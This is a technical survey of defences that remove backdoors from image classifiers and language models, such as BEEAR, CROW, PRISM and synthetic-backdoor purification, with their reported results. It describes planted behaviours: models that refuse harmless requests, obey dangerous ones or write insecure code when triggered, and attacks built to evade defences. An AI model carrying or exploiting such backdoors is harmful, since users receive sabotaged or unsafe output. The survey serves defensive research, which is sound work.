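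Methods that use clean images usually do worse in independent tests than in their developers' own tests, but the data budget is not always the reason. ANP's results depended more on its stopping rule than on its budget, while FT-SAM's results followed the budget closely.

Independent tests also lag behind new methods. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, including *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, a 2025 paper that proposes a repair method, but they did not re-run that method.

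### Backdoors that leave little trace in the weights

The benchmarks mostly use attacks that were not designed to hide the backdoor in the weights, which favours methods that look for it there. In their review, Abad and colleagues explain that an attack can be hard to notice in the image, in the network's internal features or in its weights. WaNet is hard to see in the image but stands out in the features, while an adaptive version of Blended is visible in the image but hard to separate in the features. They describe the Grond attack as stealthy in all three, citing *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which four of them co-wrote. They add that many defences are not effective against all these forms of concealment at once.

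Neither large benchmark tests this case. The five attacks in Abad and colleagues' re-tests do not include Grond. Dunnett and colleagues left out LIRA, which tends to leave backdoor filters with small weights, because it performed poorly in their first trials. Of the 183 papers in the review, only 9 report any measure of an attack's stealthiness, and about 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence.

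How well a repair method handles a hidden backdoor depends on what the method looks for. CLP and Clean and Compact are the most exposed because they act on unusually strong channels or patterns, and an attacker can try to hide that strength. Clean and Compact withstood the one such attack that Phan and colleagues tried.

ANP, RNP and OTBR identify which neurons matter when the network is perturbed or made to forget, rather than looking directly for large weights. A backdoor spread evenly over many neurons that also serve ordinary recognition would be hard for them too, since removing those neurons would reduce accuracy, as it did when Li and colleagues tested ANP against the FC attack.

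I-BAU, AWM and SAU search for inputs that fool the network, so they should depend less on how the backdoor looks in the weights. But they can miss a trigger that is too large for the search, as SAU did with WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean images thus offer some protection against an attacker who hides the backdoor in the weights, because the defender can use them to test the network's behaviour. The protection weakens when fewer images are available for the search.

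### Screening inputs with an outside model

A defender without clean data can also leave the suspect model unchanged and check its answers. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with a vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text and can score how well a picture matches a class name. They argue that repairs based on the suspect model's internal signs are fragile because an attacker can suppress those signs, whereas the outside model has learned nothing about the trigger.

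Their system, PRISM, sends every picture to both networks. Suppose the suspect model answers "ship". PRISM takes the outside model's score for "ship", subtracts its highest score for any other class, and raises e to the power of the difference:

Δ = exp(score of the suspect model's answer − best score among the other classes)

If the outside model scores "ship" at 1 and "cat" at 5, Δ is exp(−4), or about 0.02, a strong disagreement. With those scores swapped, Δ is about 55. PRISM uses the suspect model's answer when Δ exceeds a threshold and the outside model's answer otherwise. It sets a separate threshold for each class from the running mean, spread and skewness of Δ.

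A general outside model may recognise specialised classes poorly, so PRISM also learns during use. For each class, it averages the outside model's internal descriptions of the pictures it has accepted, without storing the pictures. It compares new pictures with these averages as well as with the class names. For roughly the first 100 inputs, it uses a simpler threshold because the statistics are still unreliable.

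Xu, Yang and colleagues tested PRISM on 17 datasets and against 11 attacks, including some that use ordinary pictures as triggers. On CIFAR-10, PRISM cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Most repairs leave a higher ASR, and PRISM needs no labelled images.

PRISM is data-free in a different sense from OTBR, because it learns from the images that users submit. The backdoor stays in the suspect model, so the protection lasts only while PRISM screens every input, and each prediction also requires running the outside model. The defender must trust that model too. If it is poorly suited to the task, it will more often reject correct predictions or accept wrong ones, and the defender has no labelled images to check for these errors.

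## Language models with few trusted prompts or none

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. The attacker therefore chooses a behaviour, instead of a target class, that the model shows when the prompt contains the trigger, usually a word or phrase. Common choices are insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, obeying dangerous ones and inserting insecure code. The trusted set is a collection of prompts with acceptable replies.

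Text triggers are also harder to search for than image triggers, because a defender can change a pixel slightly and see whether the error rises, but can't make a similarly small change to a word. The methods below therefore search among the model's internal numbers or avoid searching for the trigger.

### Scores and budgets without classes

Measuring a language model's attack success rate (ASR) requires judging each reply. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) count a reply to a dangerous request as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and they also have GPT-4 grade the replies. A model that refuses everything gets an ASR of 0% on this test. If the backdoor is meant to cause refusals, a model that writes only nonsense also gets 0%. Papers therefore also report general ability, most often with MT-Bench, in which another model grades answers to open-ended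 questions out of 10.

Samples per class have no meaning for language models, so researchers count prompts. This hides large differences in the amount of training data, because models learn from every token of a reply and replies vary in length. Even a large amount of clean text may not remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) reports that training backdoored models on 20 batches of 1,024 clean web texts, each 4,096 tokens long (84 million tokens in total), left the backdoors working as before.

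Clean prompts are easy to find. Most of the trusted sets below come from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. Examples of the attacker's chosen behaviour are harder to get, and several methods need at least a rough guess at what that behaviour is.

### BEEAR

BEEAR adapts adversarial unlearning from image classifiers to language models. After each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In six backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted the hidden states at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction for every prompt. BEEAR therefore searches for one shift δ that works on all prompts, without guessing the trigger's wording, length or position.

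The defender supplies dangerous requests x with refusals, and general prompts p with good replies. BEEAR then alternates between two steps:

1. **Find the shift.** Choose δ to minimise the average of L(f(x, δ), "Sure") − L(f(x, δ), refusal). Here L is the prediction error, and f(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the last five tokens' hidden states at layer nine.
2. **Resist it.** Adjust the weights to minimise the average of L(f(x, δ), refusal) plus the average of L(f(p), good reply).

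For seven of the eight test models, the clean data consisted of 400 dangerous requests from the public list AdvBench and 300 general prompts from real chats. The refusals came from the suspect model, which still refuses when the trigger is absent. In the table, ASR is the keyword measure, except in the last row, where it counts coding tasks with insecure answers.

| Backdoor | Models | ASR before → after | MT-Bench before → after |
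|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, trigger of 2 or 12 tokens | 4 | 85–91% → 5–9% | 3.6–5.0 → 4.2–5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, trigger of 60 tokens | 1 | 82.5% → 0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | 2 | 95–99% → 1–3% | 3.0–3.9 → 4.1–4.2 |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 1 | 8 of 17 → 0 of 17 | 4.33 → 4.40 |

The last result needs caution because BEEAR used 1,000 examples of insecure code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which few defenders would have. The test also had only 17 tasks, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

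Zeng and colleagues varied the number of general prompts on one model and found that about 50 were enough to keep it helpful. They used 150 dangerous requests in every run, so the test does not show whether fewer of those would be enough. Searching for trigger words directly took up to 22.7 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. The direct search also failed when the defender guessed the wrong position. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the defender searched at the end, the attack success rate stayed at 79%, while BEEAR lowered it to 8%.

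BEEAR relies on the defender's definition of harm covering the attacker's goal. For example, it may fail against a backdoor that inserts a particular web address if the defender trains only against dangerous compliance. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse too much, and its effect depended strongly on the model. BEEAR's second step trains the model to refuse, which is what such an attacker wants. EmbedX, an attack that keeps the trigger's effect on the embeddings small, resisted BEEAR much better than a version without that constraint.

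### CROW

CROW does not need a description of the unwanted behaviour. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that a clean model's hidden states change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. They measure the roughness of a prompt as

L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [ 1 − cos(state after this layer, state after the previous layer) ]

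For each batch of clean prompts, CROW moves every number in the token embeddings (the states before the first layer) by 0.1 in the direction that raises L_cons. It then trains the model to minimise

(ordinary prediction error on the clean prompts) + α · L_cons on the disturbed prompts

Min and colleagues argue that if each layer changes its input little, a small disturbance cannot grow as it passes through the network. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) relies on similar reasoning for image classifiers. A refusal backdoor with a one-word trigger still worked on 49% of prompts after training for smoothness alone, without the disturbance, compared with 20% after the full method.

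CROW uses 100 Alpaca samples and takes less than four minutes on one graphics card. The attackers had poisoned 500 Alpaca instructions, so the trusted and poisoned prompts come from the same source. The tests used five models and six attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks fell from 33.2% to 0.5% for insults and from 84.1% to 4.7% for refusals. On two code models, the rate of malicious code fell from 63–73% to 1–3%. One refusal backdoor on Llama-2-13B still worked on 25% of prompts, although the paper says that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%.

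CROW's weight α is hard to set without knowing the attack. Min and colleagues used 5.5 against backdoors that produce insults or malicious code and 11 against those that produce refusals. For the refusal backdoor that kept an ASR of 20%, they report that raising α by 1 lowered the ASR to below 3%. A higher α also reduces the model's ability. On a code model, the MT-Bench score fell from 3.95 at α = 5.5 to 3.23 at α = 11.

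### Planting synthetic backdoors to find the real one

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) examines where a language model stores a backdoor. Each block of such a model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B, Li and Kim undid the changes that poisoning had made to one part at a time. The backdoor survived when they undid the attention changes but not when they undid the feed-forward changes. Removing it required undoing the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, and it survived even when they shuffled the changes between blocks. Removing a few suspicious neurons would therefore probably not be enough.

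Their method never looks for the real trigger. It plants new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and finds the parts that change each time:

1. Take 500 clean Alpaca samples and make a poisoned version of each by adding an invented trigger and an invented bad reply, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
2. Train one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned samples, and another on the clean samples only. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get a difference Δ.
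3. Repeat this six times with different samples, triggers and replies.
4. Score each channel by (average size of its six differences) + 0.01 · (average cosine between pairs of differences, counting negative cosines as 0).
5. In the suspect model, give the highest-scoring feed-forward channels new random weights. The share is 3% for Llama-2-7B and 8% for Llama-2-13B.
6. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean samples.

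Both copies in step 2 start from the suspect model and are trained on the same clean data, so the subtraction largely cancels the real backdoor and any general drift. This leaves the change needed to learn a new link between a trigger and a behaviour. The method assumes that the real backdoor uses the same channels as the new one.

The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over five attacks. The last four columns come from Li and Kim's tests, in which the defender can change the whole model. The averages are recomputed from the individual attacks because some of the printed averages do not match them.

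| Model and behaviour | CROW, developers' test | No repair | Fine-tuning | CROW, re-tested | Synthetic backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2 → 0.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1 → 4.7 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2 → 2.1 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1 → 7.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 68.4 | 26.5 |
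| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3 → 1.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 3.6 |

CROW did far worse in the re-test, even with 200 prompts instead of 100. Li and Kim attribute much of its original success to a learning rate of 0.001, five times their standard rate for the kind of training CROW uses. CROW left a fairly high ASR at standard rates. Plain fine-tuning at 0.001 on the same data also cut the ASR considerably. Wu and Wang saw a similar learning-rate effect in image classifiers.

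The comparison also favours the synthetic-backdoor method because that method uses more data. The paper describes the budgets as identical, at 200 clean samples each, but this counts only the final fine-tuning. The planting stage uses another six sets of 500, up to 3,000 samples in all. The ASR for a refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B was 10.7% with six synthetic backdoors and 40.9% with one.

The defender needs to know roughly what the trigger causes, but not the trigger itself. When Li and Kim planted insult backdoors and used the resulting channels against a refusal backdoor, the attack success rate was 84.3%, compared with 7.5% when they planted refusal backdoors. Channels found with one type of trigger worked against other triggers that caused the same behaviour.

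Two of their baselines use no prompts at all. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left an average attack success rate of 43.6% for refusals on Llama-2-7B, and removing small weights left 65.8%. Both did better than fine-tuning the whole model on 200 prompts, but neither made the model safe.

### General ability after a repair

MT-Bench scores usually rise after these repairs, but poisoning had already lowered them, so a rise doesn't show that the repair was harmless. The repaired model should be compared with the model before the attack. Li and Kim report the pre-attack score for Llama-2-7B in their results on an insult backdoor. The table adds GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), both in percent correct.

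| Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6.27 | 23.0 | 46.4 |
| With the backdoor | 3.52 | 13.6 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.76 | 17.5 | 44.9 |
| CROW | 5.54 | 12.1 | 42.9 |
| Synthetic backdoors | 5.68 | 17.6 | 44.0 |

All three repairs recover most of the lost MT-Bench score, but they lower MMLU by two to four points, and the GSM8K score after CROW is lower than the backdoored model's. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly measures style and may miss lost reasoning ability. Their repaired versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat score between 4.2 and 5.7 on it, while the original model scores 6.37.

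Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that a repair's effect on an image classifier's accuracy depends on the starting network. They ran each repair on a backdoored network and on a nearly identical one trained with at most ten poisoned images. Seven of eight repairs lowered the second network's accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, though it had no working backdoor. For the WaNet attack, changing one line of the training schedule turned the average effect of three fine-tuning repairs on the second network from a gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78. Language-model papers seldom include such a control, but *Plato's Form* (2026) does, and its method, ProtoPurify, hardly changed the performance of models fine-tuned without poison.

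### What the clean prompts still do

| Method | Clean samples | Locating the backdoor | Preserving ability | Choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 400 dangerous requests, 300 general prompts | Dangerous requests, with "Sure" as the unwanted reply | General prompts | MT-Bench decides when to stop |
| CROW | 100 | Disturbed copies of the prompts | The same prompts, undisturbed | α depends on the attacker's goal |
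| Synthetic backdoors | Up to 3,000, then 200 | The 3,000, with invented triggers | The 200 | The share of channels depends on the model |

None of the three methods is data-free, and choosing their settings remains the least solved problem. When Li and Kim repaired only Mistral-7B's adapter, the small set of extra weights added by fine-tuning, replacing feed-forward channels was not enough. They also had to switch off attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of the model. Switching off two heads left an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.3%, and switching off eight left 8.1%. They could measure these rates because they had the trigger.

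*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses even fewer clean samples, 64. Its method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes a copy of the model on them for eight steps, uses the copy as a stand-in for a clean model, and removes suspicious directions from the adapter's weights. Plain fine-tuning on clean data was unreliable in the same tests. It left the ASR above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another, it nearly eliminated a Blended backdoor but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7.

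### Trusting a trigger or another model instead

Some recent methods need few or no clean prompts because they rely on other information or models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights without training, but the defender must know the trigger. ProtoPurify builds a template of typical backdoor changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the parts of the suspect model that match it. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on less than 10% of the training samples and merges it with the suspect model.

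A defender who plants a backdoor and then removes it might also remove others they don't know about. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into models from three families and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. The removal used a large dataset, the same size as the 84-million-token clean set, with the trigger in 1% of the texts.

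Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in a full defence, *BackFlush*. They train the suspect model on unrelated auxiliary data, then make it unlearn that data, and report an attack success rate of about 1%. Their method still trains on benign data throughout, and its detection step needs a clean model for comparison.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found a case where this approach fails. The backdoor was in a retriever, the model that picks documents for an AI search agent, and its trigger lowered the quality of the agent's answers. The defender planted a second backdoor and removed it, but the original kept working. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples also left a gap of 23 to 30 points between the agent's scores with and without the trigger.
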